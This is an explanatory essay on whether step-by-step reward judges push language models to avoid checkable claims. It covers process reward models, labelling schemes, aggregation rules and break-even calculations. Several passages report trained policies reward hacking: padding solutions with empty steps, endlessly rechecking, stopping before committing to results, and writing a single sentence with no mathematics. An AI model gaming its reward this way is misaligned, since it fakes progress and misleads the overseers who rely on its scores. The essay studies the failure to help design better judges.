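# Do stepwise judges reward postponing checkable claims over committing to them?

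## How stepwise judges score reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often have a second model grade that reasoning one step at a time. A step consisting only of "let's solve this step by step" contains no mistake, but a step with a calculation might. Does this kind of grading teach models to put off saying anything a reader could find wrong?

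A stepwise judge is any model that scores the individual steps of a piece of reasoning. Whether it rewards postponing checkable claims over committing to them depends on where one step ends and the next begins, what the judge learned from, and how the developer combines its scores. The most important factor is whether the developer uses the scores only to select an answer or also to train the model that wrote it.

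### What counts as a step

Language models get more problems right if they write out some working before they answer. For example, if asked how much change Ana gets from $50 after buying three tickets at $12 each, a model may write "three tickets cost $36", then "50 minus 36 is 14", then "the answer is 14". Each line is a step, and the model that writes the steps is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever determines the next move from the situation so far, which here is the question and the earlier steps.

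Nothing in the text determines where a step ends, so developers adopt a rule. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their model to put each step on a new line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, show a solution about complex numbers in which the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" become one step and the equation they introduce becomes the next. The judge then has to score a step with nothing in it that could be right or wrong. Xiong and colleagues instead taught the policy to divide its own solutions into chunks, each with a single purpose, which keeps the introduction and the equation together. Some steps without content therefore result from the splitting rule and would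 appear even if training had never rewarded them.

### Why grade steps at all

The simplest way to grade a solution is to compare its final answer with the known one. This outcome reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it treats every step alike. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) judged every step in 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% were right in solutions with an incorrect one. Scoring only the final answer rewards those wrong steps and penalises the right ones.

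The alternative, process supervision, took its current form in two papers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first full comparison of process and outcome supervision, on grade-school word problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning one that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. All earlier steps counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

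A model that imitated human-written solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, close to the 23.5% for a model that learned from final answers alone. Reasoning errors differed more. Among problems with a correct final answer, the model trained without any human-written steps still made a reasoning error in 12.4% of cases at best, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with step-level feedback. These reasoning error rates are noisy because raters often disagreed. Surprisingly, when reward models were trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right, their predictions matched the step labels more closely than the outcome labels they had learned from.

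Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. This time, step-level feedback also led to more correct final answers. On recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions with the step-trained judge gave 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-trained judge and 61.3% for a majority vote. They attributed the earlier near-tie to the small number of step labels. They also argued that process supervision is safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a model trained on outcomes may learn to exploit an imperfect measure of success.

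### Two kinds of judge

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to output a score for each reasoning step. In its original form it is a classifier. The survey by Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, writes the score of step *t* as

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t)),

where x is the question, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the model's raw output, and σ squeezes that output into the range from 0 to 1. Training moves r_t towards the label of the step. The result is a bare number, with no reason attached.

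A generative judge writes a critique of the step, then a verdict. Its score is often the probability it gives to the word "yes" relative to "no". Developers can train such a judge, as Xiong and colleagues did by rewarding it for verdicts that matched the labels, or they can prompt a general-purpose language model to act as one. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) describes a variant in which a general decision model, with no special training, returns probabilities without writing any text.

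It is not obvious whether prompted or fine-tuned judges are better. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, found that prompted models often do worse than fine-tuned ones. Zhang and colleagues' results from early 2025 are more mixed. They used ProcessBench, a benchmark on which the judge must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. Performance is measured by F1, which balances success on flawed and error-free solutions. Their best fine-tuned process reward model scored 78.3, above a prompted GPT-4o at 61.9 but below a prompted o1-mini, a model built for reasoning, at 87.9. The quality of the underlying model probably matters more than whether it is prompted or fine-tuned.

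### Where the labels come from

Human labels are the most direct source and the most expensive. Lightman and colleagues' annotators marked each step positive, negative or "neutral".

Monte Carlo labelling replaces the annotator with repeated sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took a partial solution, had a model finish it N times from the step in question, and checked the final answers. This gives two possible labels:

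- soft label = (number of correct finishes) / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one finish is correct, otherwise 0

If three of eight finishes are correct, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Sampling at every step takes a lot of compute, so *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes a binary search for the first error. If any finish from the midpoint is correct, the first error is probably in the second half. Otherwise, it is probably in the first half. A sixteen-step solution needs about four rounds of sampling instead of sixteen.

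These labels measure how likely the solution is to succeed after a step, rather than whether the step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the name PRM for both. The two can differ because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak model may fail after a correct one. An opening line with no content gets a hard label of 1 if the model can solve the problem even once in eight tries after writing it.

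Labels can also come from another language model prompted to check each step. Zhang and colleagues compared all three sources by training the same base model on labels from each.

| Source of labels | Solutions | Finding errors (ProcessBench F1) | Picking the best of 8 answers (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

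The order reverses between the last two columns. The paper's explanation is that picking answers only tests whether the final answer is right, so a judge that tolerates bad reasoning behind a correct answer is not penalized. The accuracy differences are small, however, and I would not rely on them; the gap in finding errors is much larger. Keeping only solutions where the language model and the Monte Carlo method agreed on where the error was left about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

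### From step scores to one score

A developer comparing whole solutions needs an aggregation rule, which combines the step scores into one. For example, two solutions to the same problem might have three steps each. Solution A has a weak middle step, with scores of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.9. Solution B's scores are more even, at 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75.

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
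| Sum | 2.35 | 2.30 | A |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.45 | B |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.75 | A |

Multiplying the step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that the step is correct, because the product then estimates the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues used the product and noted a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, which scores a solution by its weakest step. The two methods may not differ much in practice. When Lightman and colleagues chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, they got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

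The last-step rule suits judges trained on Monte Carlo labels. Each of their scores already estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that point, so the final score covers the whole solution. Multiplying the scores would count the same doubt several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step worked best for such judges, while the product and the minimum worked better for judges trained on labels from people or language models. Summing the scores is common when a judge scores an agent's actions, but any extra step with a positive score then raises the total.

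### Choosing, searching and training

The mildest use of the scores is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, applied this to data analysis, where a step consists of reasoning, the code that follows from it and the code's output. General-purpose PRMs did no better than a majority vote. They missed code that ran without errors but gave a wrong result, such as a map without the buffer zone that the agent reported drawing, and they penalised useful trial and error, such as guessing a column name. The team's own judge can run code to check a step and has a middle grade for mistakes that the agent can correct. It improved results on one data-analysis benchmark by 11.28%.

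A judge can also guide a search while the solution is still being written. In one of Uesato and colleagues' set-ups, the policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, and the next round started from the highest-scoring one. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) applies a similar method to retrieval, where a model looks up documents before answering. Its PRM checks whether a step is logical and whether the documents support it. The PRM guides a search through a tree of possible steps, and the policy then learns to prefer the better branches. The trained model matched the reference answer exactly on 34.5% of questions, averaged over five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% when branches were scored only on their final answers.

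Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the policy itself. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, each solution receives a reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded text more likely and the rest less so. In GRPO, a widely used method, the size of the push is the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If four solutions earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a solution gets the same advantage. With step scores, the advantage can vary within a solution. Wang and colleagues used an older method, PPO, to train a small model with a reward at the end of each step, which raised its accuracy on grade-school problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8%.

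*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted language model to grade each step of medical reasoning against criteria designed with clinicians, such as whether the policy had weighed the evidence it retrieved. It added the resulting step advantage to the outcome advantage with a weight of only 0.05. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.2% accuracy over seven benchmarks, compared with 56.5% with outcome rewards alone. A single process reward for the whole episode gave 56.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from attaching the scores to particular steps.

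### Why training is the hard case

When a judge only ranks finished answers, its mistakes matter only if the policy happens to write an answer that triggers them, which is more likely in a larger pool. Lightman and colleagues found that their outcome-trained judge got slightly worse on the easiest problems as the number of candidates grew, because the pool then included wrong answers that it scored too highly. Their process reward model (PRM) did not show this decline on the same solutions, but they deliberately left reinforcement learning out of the study.

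A judge's errors matter much more in reinforcement learning. If the judge slightly overrates a phrase, an update makes that phrase more common in the policy's solutions, and the effect compounds over hundreds of updates. This is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. It does not require any intention to deceive.

Policies trained on scores of their reasoning can go wrong in quite different ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a policy that broke simple operations into needless sub-steps when part of its reward was an average of step scores. Xie and colleagues studied a policy trained on a single rubric score for each whole response, which gave credit for visible self-correction. On a set of competition problems, 48.1% of its attempts kept rewriting and rechecking earlier work, often without finishing. Tying the rubric to individual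 steps and separating it from the outcome reward cut this to 26.5%.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes the closest case to the model that announces a solution and stops, a video-editing agent trained with both a process reward and an outcome reward. After about 30 updates, the process reward continued to rise while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. Phasing out the process reward between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, though on three of the task types the agent then scored 0.568, barely above the 0.559 achieved with outcome rewards alone. That judge rewarded inspection and reflection, but a judge that simply doesn't penalise empty steps creates a weaker incentive. Whether that incentive changes what a model writes depends on how the judge scores an empty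 step compared with a claim that might be wrong.

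## What counts as committing, deferring, hedging and restating

A reader has to tell an empty step from a claim that might be wrong before comparing the two. Take the question "How many positive divisors has 360?" The divisors are the whole numbers that divide 360 exactly, such as 1, 8 and 45. One way to count them is to write 360 as a product of primes, 2^3 × 3^2 × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. This works because a divisor can contain the factor 2 zero to three times, the factor 3 zero to two times, and the factor 5 zero times or once.

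A policy working on this question might write any of these steps:

| Step | Kind | Could a reader find it false? | Does it add anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5" | Committing | Yes, by multiplying | Yes |
| "Next we factorise 360" | Deferring | Only by reading on | No result |
| "I think it has 24" | Hedged | Yes, by counting | Yes |
| "The prime factors determine the count" | Vague | Depends on the reading | Very little |
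| "We need the number of divisors of 360" | Restating | Only if it misquotes the question | No |

The two right-hand columns give the tests. A checkable claim is a statement that a reader could find to be false with the means at hand. A committing step contains at least one checkable claim that is not already in the question or the earlier steps, and an empty step contains none. The kinds can overlap. For example, "I think it has 24" is hedged, but it also commits to a number.

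### Could a reader find it false?

This test comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it to distinguish science from other accounts of the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that scientific theories have potential falsifiers, which are possible observations that would show them to be false. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted a different shift in starlight near the sun than Newton's did, so Arthur Eddington's eclipse measurements in 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought that no observation could refute psychoanalysis in this way. An analyst can cite repression of a desire to explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and sublimation of the same desire to explain why another man dives in to save the child.

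A statement that rules out more possibilities has more content and is easier to refute. "The count is even" rules out the odd numbers, "the count is from 20 to 30" leaves eleven possibilities, and "the count is 24" leaves one. If the count is 24, all three are true. But the last implies the other two, so it can never be more probable than either, and someone who only wants to avoid error should choose a weaker statement. Popper instead valued what he called boldness, a willingness to risk being wrong.

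Popper had observations in mind, but no observation could change the number of divisors of 360. For arithmetic, we can use a calculation instead. The reader multiplies 8 × 9 × 5, and any result other than 360 would refute the factorisation. This makes the factorisation falsifiable, even though it is correct.

The phrase "with the means at hand" matters because a claim can be precise and still be impossible to check in practice. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to learn from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too imprecise to judge, and the information needed to judge the precise ones could be hard to find. In mathematics, "the 10^100th decimal digit of pi is 7" is precise, but nobody can compute that digit. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the reader's tools, and a judge that can run code can check more steps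 than one that only reads.

Claiming that something exists is a common way to sound specific without much risk of being proved wrong. The logical empiricists, a group of philosophers, proposed to judge statements by whether someone could in principle verify them. Popper objected that this test would count "unicorns exist" as scientific, although nobody could ever show it to be false, because failing to find a unicorn in one place doesn't rule out unicorns elsewhere. "There is a neat formula for this" has the same weakness. But a reader can check "360 has a divisor between 50 and 70" by trying every number in that range (60 works).

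### Does it add anything?

Strict logic can't settle this test, because the answer 24 already follows from the question. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes a more practical standard from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. He modelled argument as a game in which each player has a commitment set, a running record of the statements that the player has made or accepted. Players are also committed to whatever *clearly* follows from those statements. After "360 = 2^3 × 3^2 × 5", the step "360 = 8 × 9 × 5" adds almost nothing, but "The count is 4 × 3 × 2" adds something because the reader needs another rule to get there. What counts as clear varies between readers, so some cases will be borderline.

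Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, treats commitment as something others infer from what a person says and does, rather than as a state of mind. This definition suits language models because a reader can work out what the policy commits to in a transcript without deciding whether it believes anything.

Philosophers disagree about what commitment involves, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes two main views. Charles Peirce held that a person who asserts something becomes liable to a penalty if it turns out to be false. Robert Brandom holds that the speaker takes on a duty to defend the claim if challenged. A developer who trains on step scores imposes a penalty much like Peirce's, while a person checking the transcript is more likely to ask for grounds, as in Brandom's view.

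Restating steps carry little of either burden. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, separates assertions, which the speaker must defend if asked, from concessions, which the speaker only allows the other side to use. When the policy repeats that the number is 360, it makes a concession, because the number came from whoever asked and nobody would expect the policy to prove it. A restating step can still misquote the question, for example by asking for the divisors of 306. It can also settle how to read the question, as in "We want positive divisors, so −8 does not count." Counting negative divisors as well would make the answer 48.

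### Deferring steps and plans

Some sentences are more like promises than claims. J. L. Austin, who founded the study of speech acts (things people do by speaking, such as asserting, asking and warning), classed promising and stating an intention as commissives. "Next we factorise 360" is a commissive. No mathematical fact could make it false when the policy writes it. The policy may fail to follow through, but the reader can only find that out from later steps.

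A policy can postpone a proof without postponing the claim. If it writes "we will show below that the count is 24", the reader can already check the number. In Hamblin's game, 24 would enter the commitment set at once, and the other player could ask why. If the policy instead writes "we will find the count below", it postpones the claim too, because it gives no number. The reader would have nothing to check if the policy stopped there, whereas stopping after the first sentence would leave an unsupported claim that happens to be true.

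Plans are harder to classify. "To count the divisors, we will add one to each exponent and multiply" does no arithmetic on 360, but a reader can test the method on a smaller number. Since 12 = 2^2 × 3, the method gives 3 × 2 = 6, and 12 does have six divisors: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. A plan to multiply the exponents without adding one would give 2, which is wrong. A plan specific enough to test therefore contains a checkable claim, that the method works, so the step counts as committing. "Next we factorise 360" isn't specific enough, because factorising is always possible and the step leaves open what the policy will do with the factors.

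### Hedged and vague steps

A hedge weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim. In *Hedged Assertion*, Benton and van Elswyk (2020) compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both present the same proposition, but the speaker takes less responsibility for it in the second. On their account, a plain assertion presents the speaker as knowing, and a hedge signals something weaker. This is why a speaker can naturally add "but I don't know that she did" to the hedged sentence, while adding it to the plain one sounds contradictory.

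Benton and van Elswyk set aside expressions that make the content itself less precise. The same distinction separates hedged steps from vague ones. A hedged step such as "I think it has 20" still gives a number, so a reader who counts 24 can answer "that's false". Most hedged steps therefore pass the same tests as the plain claim.

Some hedges become part of the claim. If someone asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" is a hedged answer about Jane. If someone asks who *probably* left, the same words are a claim about probability, and learning that Jane stayed doesn't straightforwardly refute it. "It could be 20" often works this way. A reader who counts 24 has shown that the answer is not 20, but hasn't straightforwardly refuted the policy, which wrote only that 20 was possible.

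A vague step may contain no words of uncertainty. "The prime factors determine the count" sounds confident, but taken literally it is false, because 30 and 360 have the same prime factors (2, 3 and 5), yet 30 has 8 divisors and 360 has 24. If "prime factors" includes repeats, so that 360 has three 2s and two 3s, the sentence is true. A writer faced with the counterexample can choose the second reading, much as Popper's analyst could explain either man's behaviour.

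A clear claim can also become vague when challenged. Popper accepted repairs to a theory after a failed prediction if they led to new predictions. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune. Popper rejected repairs that only protected the theory. Suppose the policy writes that 360 has 20 divisors and a reader objects. "The list missed 8, 24, 40 and 120" is a good repair, because the reader can check each number. The reply "There are 20 divisors in the relevant sense" only protects the original claim, since it gives the reader nothing new to check.

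In ordinary conversation, a vague answer can be informative. In an example from the philosopher Paul Grice, someone asks where John spends the summer and gets the answer "Somewhere in Canada". The listener infers that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada. But that inference assumes that the speaker is trying to be as informative as possible. That assumption is much less safe for a policy trained on step scores, which may have learned to write vaguely because vague steps scored well.

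### Vague forecasts and stated probabilities

Forecasters face a similar choice between making claims that others can score and making claims that only sound bold. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes high-status pundits who appear to make risky predictions but don't. They describe a vivid scenario without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can measure their accuracy. He thinks this may be a rational way to keep one's credibility in an unpredictable world.

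People can mean different probabilities by the same words, even when the event is clear. The Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015) recounts that in 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent of the CIA had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

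A number removes that ambiguity, although one outcome can rarely show that the number was wrong. A prediction market once gave a 75% chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Obamacare. The court upheld it, which was an outcome the market had given a 25% chance. With many forecasts, however, a reader can check whether events given a 75% chance happen about three quarters of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

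(p − o)^2,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, and lower is better.

"I am 80% sure that it has 24 divisors" is a hedged step, but both the answer and the stated confidence can be checked. The reader can check the 24 immediately, and can check the 80% by collecting a hundred statements made with 80% confidence and seeing whether about eighty are right.

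Vaguer hedges make forecasts less accurate on average. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common ways of expressing uncertainty. Phrases such as "we believe" convey little more than that something is more likely than not, which amounts to two categories. Rounding to two categories made Brier scores 31% worse on average. Rounding to the seven official phrases then recommended to US intelligence analysts, each with a defined range, made them only 0.7% worse. The loss was greater for the best forecasters, whose scores were 6.1% worse even with the seven phrases.

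These figures come from rounding numbers after the fact, so they leave out the confusion added when readers interpret the same phrase differently. They also concern people forecasting politics, and a policy's stated probabilities may be much less reliable. Still, they suggest that the main problem with "I think" is how little it shows about the degree of doubt. Experiments are needed to find out whether judges score such wording sensibly.

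### Honest uncertainty and evasion

"I do not know how many divisors 360 has" makes no claim about 360, so it is an empty step, but it may also be the best thing to write. Treating every empty step as evasive would penalize a policy for admitting ignorance.

Walton points out that a player in Hamblin's game could answer "No commitment" to every question, because the game had no rules for winning or losing that would make a player take a position. Walton's later games divided each player's commitments into a light side, which the player has expressed, and a dark side, which the player holds but has not made explicit. If a player answers "No commitment" about a statement on their dark side, the statement moves to the light side, where the opponent can use it. A player who really has no such commitment faces no penalty.

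Likewise, an empty step in a transcript is evasive if it replaces a claim the policy had good grounds to make, and honest if the policy had no such claim. The wording alone can't distinguish the two, but a developer could test for the difference by stopping the policy after "I do not know" and asking it for a number twenty times. If it answers 24 nineteen times, it probably had a usable answer and left it out. If the answers are scattered, the admission was accurate. The test is rough because a policy can be consistently wrong, but it doesn't require guessing at intentions.

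Conjectures should count in the policy's favour. "Perhaps we add one to each exponent and multiply; let us try it on 12" makes a checkable claim and proposes a test. If the test fails, the policy should drop the idea. Krabbe argues that a person who never retracts anything, even when faced with cogent arguments, is hardly reasonable, but that constant retraction makes discussion impossible. He would allow more freedom to retract when people are exploring a question than when they are building a proof. A judge that treats every abandoned conjecture as a mistake discourages useful trial and error, but the policy can guess wildly if there is no penalty for withdrawing a conjecture.

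When a step draws a conclusion from a supposition, the policy claims only that the conclusion follows, not that either is true. For example, "Suppose the count is odd; then 360 is a perfect square" is a correct step, because only square numbers have an odd number of divisors. Since 360 lies between 18^2 = 324 and 19^2 = 361, it isn't a square, so the policy can reject the supposition in the next step.

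A re-check adds something if it tests the earlier result in a new way. "The factorisation above is correct" is close to a restatement. "The divisors form twelve pairs that multiply to 360, from 1 × 360 to 18 × 20" reaches the total of 24 divisors by another route, so a mistake in either count would probably make the two disagree. Without this distinction, a judge that rewards checking would also reward a policy for repeating the same line.

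Some postponement is good practice. A policy that outputs 24 before doing any work is guessing, and most philosophical accounts of assertion require a speaker to have some grounds for a claim. In a long solution, a short plan also helps the reader see why a calculation is there. Even Popper thought untestable ideas could be useful and might become testable later, as happened with Copernicus's sun-centred model.

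The value of a deferring step therefore depends on whether the promised work arrives. A person reading the finished transcript can check this, but a stepwise judge that sees only the question and the steps so far has to score "next we factorise 360" before any factorisation exists. At that point, a plan that the policy will carry out can be worded identically to one that it will abandon.

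## When saying nothing scores higher than making a claim

How a judge should score "Next we factorise 360", a step that makes no claim, depends on what the score measures. Developers use step scores to measure three different things, and an empty step scores differently under each. The calculations in this section are original to this reference unless the text names a source.

### Three meanings of a step score

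A no-error score asks only whether the step contains a mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) writes it as a probability:

r_t = P(step t contains no error, given the question and steps 1 to t).

"Next we factorise 360" contains no error, so a perfect judge gives it 1.

A success-probability score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from this point. That chance depends on which model writes the rest of the solution, called the reference policy here. In the notation of Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, the score is

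Q_t = P(the final answer is right, given steps 1 to t, if the reference policy writes the rest).

An empty step leaves the solution roughly where it was, so it gets about the same score as the step before it. The scores don't match exactly, because restating a problem may help a weak model and a long preamble uses up space.

A progress score is the change that the step brings:

A_t = Q_t − Q_(t−1).

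An empty step changes the reference policy's chance of success by about zero. Suppose that chance is 60% from the current point, a correct claim raises it to 75%, and a wrong claim makes the solution fail.

| Score | Empty step | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-error | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success-probability | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Progress | 0 | +0.15 | −0.6 |

The no-error score is the only one that pays a correct claim no more than an empty step.

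### Break-even confidence

Suppose a policy can write either an empty step or a claim that is right with probability p. The claim earns p × r_correct + (1 − p) × r_wrong on average. Setting this equal to r_empty and solving for p gives the break-even confidence:

p* = (r_empty − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong).

If the claim is less likely than p* to be right, the empty step scores higher on average.

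With a real judge, p* can be very high. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows a judge giving between 0.93 and 0.98 to steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which contributed nothing to the solution. The paper doesn't report what the judge would have given a claim instead, so this example assumes 0.95 for a correct claim and 0.20 for a wrong one. If an empty step scores 0.93, p* is 0.73 / 0.75, or about 0.97. If it scores 0.98, p* is 1.04, so even a claim certain to be correct would score lower than an empty step.

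A more accurate judge would not remove the incentive to postpone claims, because the incentive comes from what the score measures. A judge that makes no errors gives 1 to an empty step, 1 to a correct claim and 0 to a wrong claim, so the break-even confidence p* is exactly 1. A policy that is 99% sure of a claim still loses 0.01 on average by stating it instead of leaving the step empty.

Something similar happened with human judges and no training. In the early labelling for Lightman and colleagues, a solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Neutral steps were reasonable and correct but did not advance the solution, and solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences" of them. Some of these steps contained easy calculations, so not all were strictly empty, but choosing harmless steps over wrong ones was enough to stall solutions.

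The most direct way to lower the break-even confidence, p*, is to give empty steps a lower score. *PRISM* (2026) scores a correct step as 1, a neutral step as 0.5 and an incorrect step as 0. If the judge labels empty steps neutral, p* is 0.5, and any claim that is more likely right than wrong has a higher expected score than an empty step. That may encourage too much guessing, but a developer can raise p* by raising the neutral score, and a neutral score of 0.8 makes p* 0.8. *PRISM* uses its scores to guide inference and does not train a policy on them.

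Another option is to reward each step with the logarithm of its no-error probability, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Since log 1 = 0, a perfect judge then gives an empty step no reward, and padding no longer raises the total. However, logarithms also widen the gap between low and high scores. With the same three scores as before (0.93, 0.20 and 0.95), p* rises from 0.97 to 0.99, which makes avoidance slightly more attractive.

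### How difficulty changes what an empty step earns

A perfect judge that scores steps by whether they are free of errors gives an empty step a score of 1 on any problem. If steps are instead scored by the reference policy's probability of success, the same step gets 0.9 on a problem the policy usually solves and 0.05 on one it rarely solves.

Hard labels, which need only one correct finish, blur this difference. With eight finishes, an empty step gets a label of 1 with probability

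1 − (1 − q)^8,

where q is the chance that one finish succeeds. If q is 0.3, this comes to 0.94. If q is 0.05, it is 0.34. On problems of moderate difficulty, hard labels therefore turn a success-probability score into something close to a no-error score. This may explain the high scores in Gao and colleagues' example, since Gao and colleagues trained their judge on labels of this kind, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the finishes.

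Requiring more of the eight finishes to succeed before calling a step correct would help with empty steps, but it seems to make the judge worse overall. When Zhang and colleagues raised this threshold, their judges got worse at both finding errors and picking answers, so they recommend calling a step correct if even one finish succeeds. Developers who follow that advice will label most empty steps correct unless the problem is very hard.

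### How the aggregation rule matters

The effect on a whole solution depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a solution has one step so far, which a perfect no-error judge scores 1 and a success-probability judge scores 0.6. The policy can stop, add an empty step, or add a claim that is right 80% of the time. As before, the claim moves the chance of success to 0.75 if it is right and to 0 if it is wrong. The table gives the expected score for each choice.

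| Rule | No-error: stop | No-error: empty step | No-error: claim | Success: stop | Success: empty step | Success: claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Product | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Last step | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the no-error judge, the empty step beats the claim under every rule. With the success-probability judge, the two tie on average under every rule except the minimum. The judge's score after the claim is 0.75 four times out of five and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, the same as before. Under the minimum, a rise to 0.75 doesn't help, because the earlier 0.6 is still the lowest score, but a fall to 0 brings the result down to 0. The claim's expected score is therefore 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48, compared with 0.6 for the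 empty step.

The sum has the more obvious flaw, because padding can raise it. In Gao and colleagues' example, even a step consisting of the word "ready" added 0.12 to the total. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) points out that the possible range of a sum grows with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that the problem can be serious even when the scores are exact probabilities of success. They construct a case in which the policy with the highest summed score falls short of the best achievable outcome by at least a third of the full reward.

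Ending the solution at the first error gives the policy more reason to avoid claims. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme that gives a reward of 1 for each correct step, then gives a negative reward and stops the solution at the first mistake. Suppose the penalty is −1 and there is room for ten more steps after this one. An empty step followed by ten more empty steps earns 11. A claim that is right 90% of the time, followed by ten empty steps when it is right, earns an average of 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 1 = 9.8. Making the claim therefore loses the policy 1.2 on average, and it would lose more with more room left, because an error also forfeits the reward for every later step.

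Scoring a solution by the product or the minimum of its step scores prevents unlimited padding, but it also lowers the expected score of long chains of claims. Suppose a solution makes ten claims, each independently right 95% of the time, and a perfect judge gives each step 1 if it has no error and 0 if it does. Under either rule, the expected score is the chance that all ten claims are right, about 0.60, while a solution with no claims scores 1. The two rules differ when the judge is imperfect. If it gives twenty empty steps 0.98 each, their product is 0.67 but their minimum is still 0.98, so the product discourages padding far more than the minimum, which barely does.

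Averaging the step scores, one of three rules defined in *VersaPRM* (2025), rewards padding only when a solution contains an error. A solution with one wrong step in four averages 0.75, and adding six empty steps raises this to 0.9. Adding trivial claims raises the average just as much. This is consistent with *ScalePRM*, where a policy stretched one solution from 19 steps to 39 by splitting up simple arithmetic.

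The last-step rule is risky with a no-error judge. If the judge grades only the newest step, a policy can follow a wrong claim with "This completes the solution" and score 1. Developers usually pair judges and rules more sensibly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the last step's score for a judge that estimates success and the minimum step score for a judge that looks for the first error. In the table, the second pairing rewards avoidance most clearly, and the policy they trained on it ended up writing a single sentence with no mathematics.

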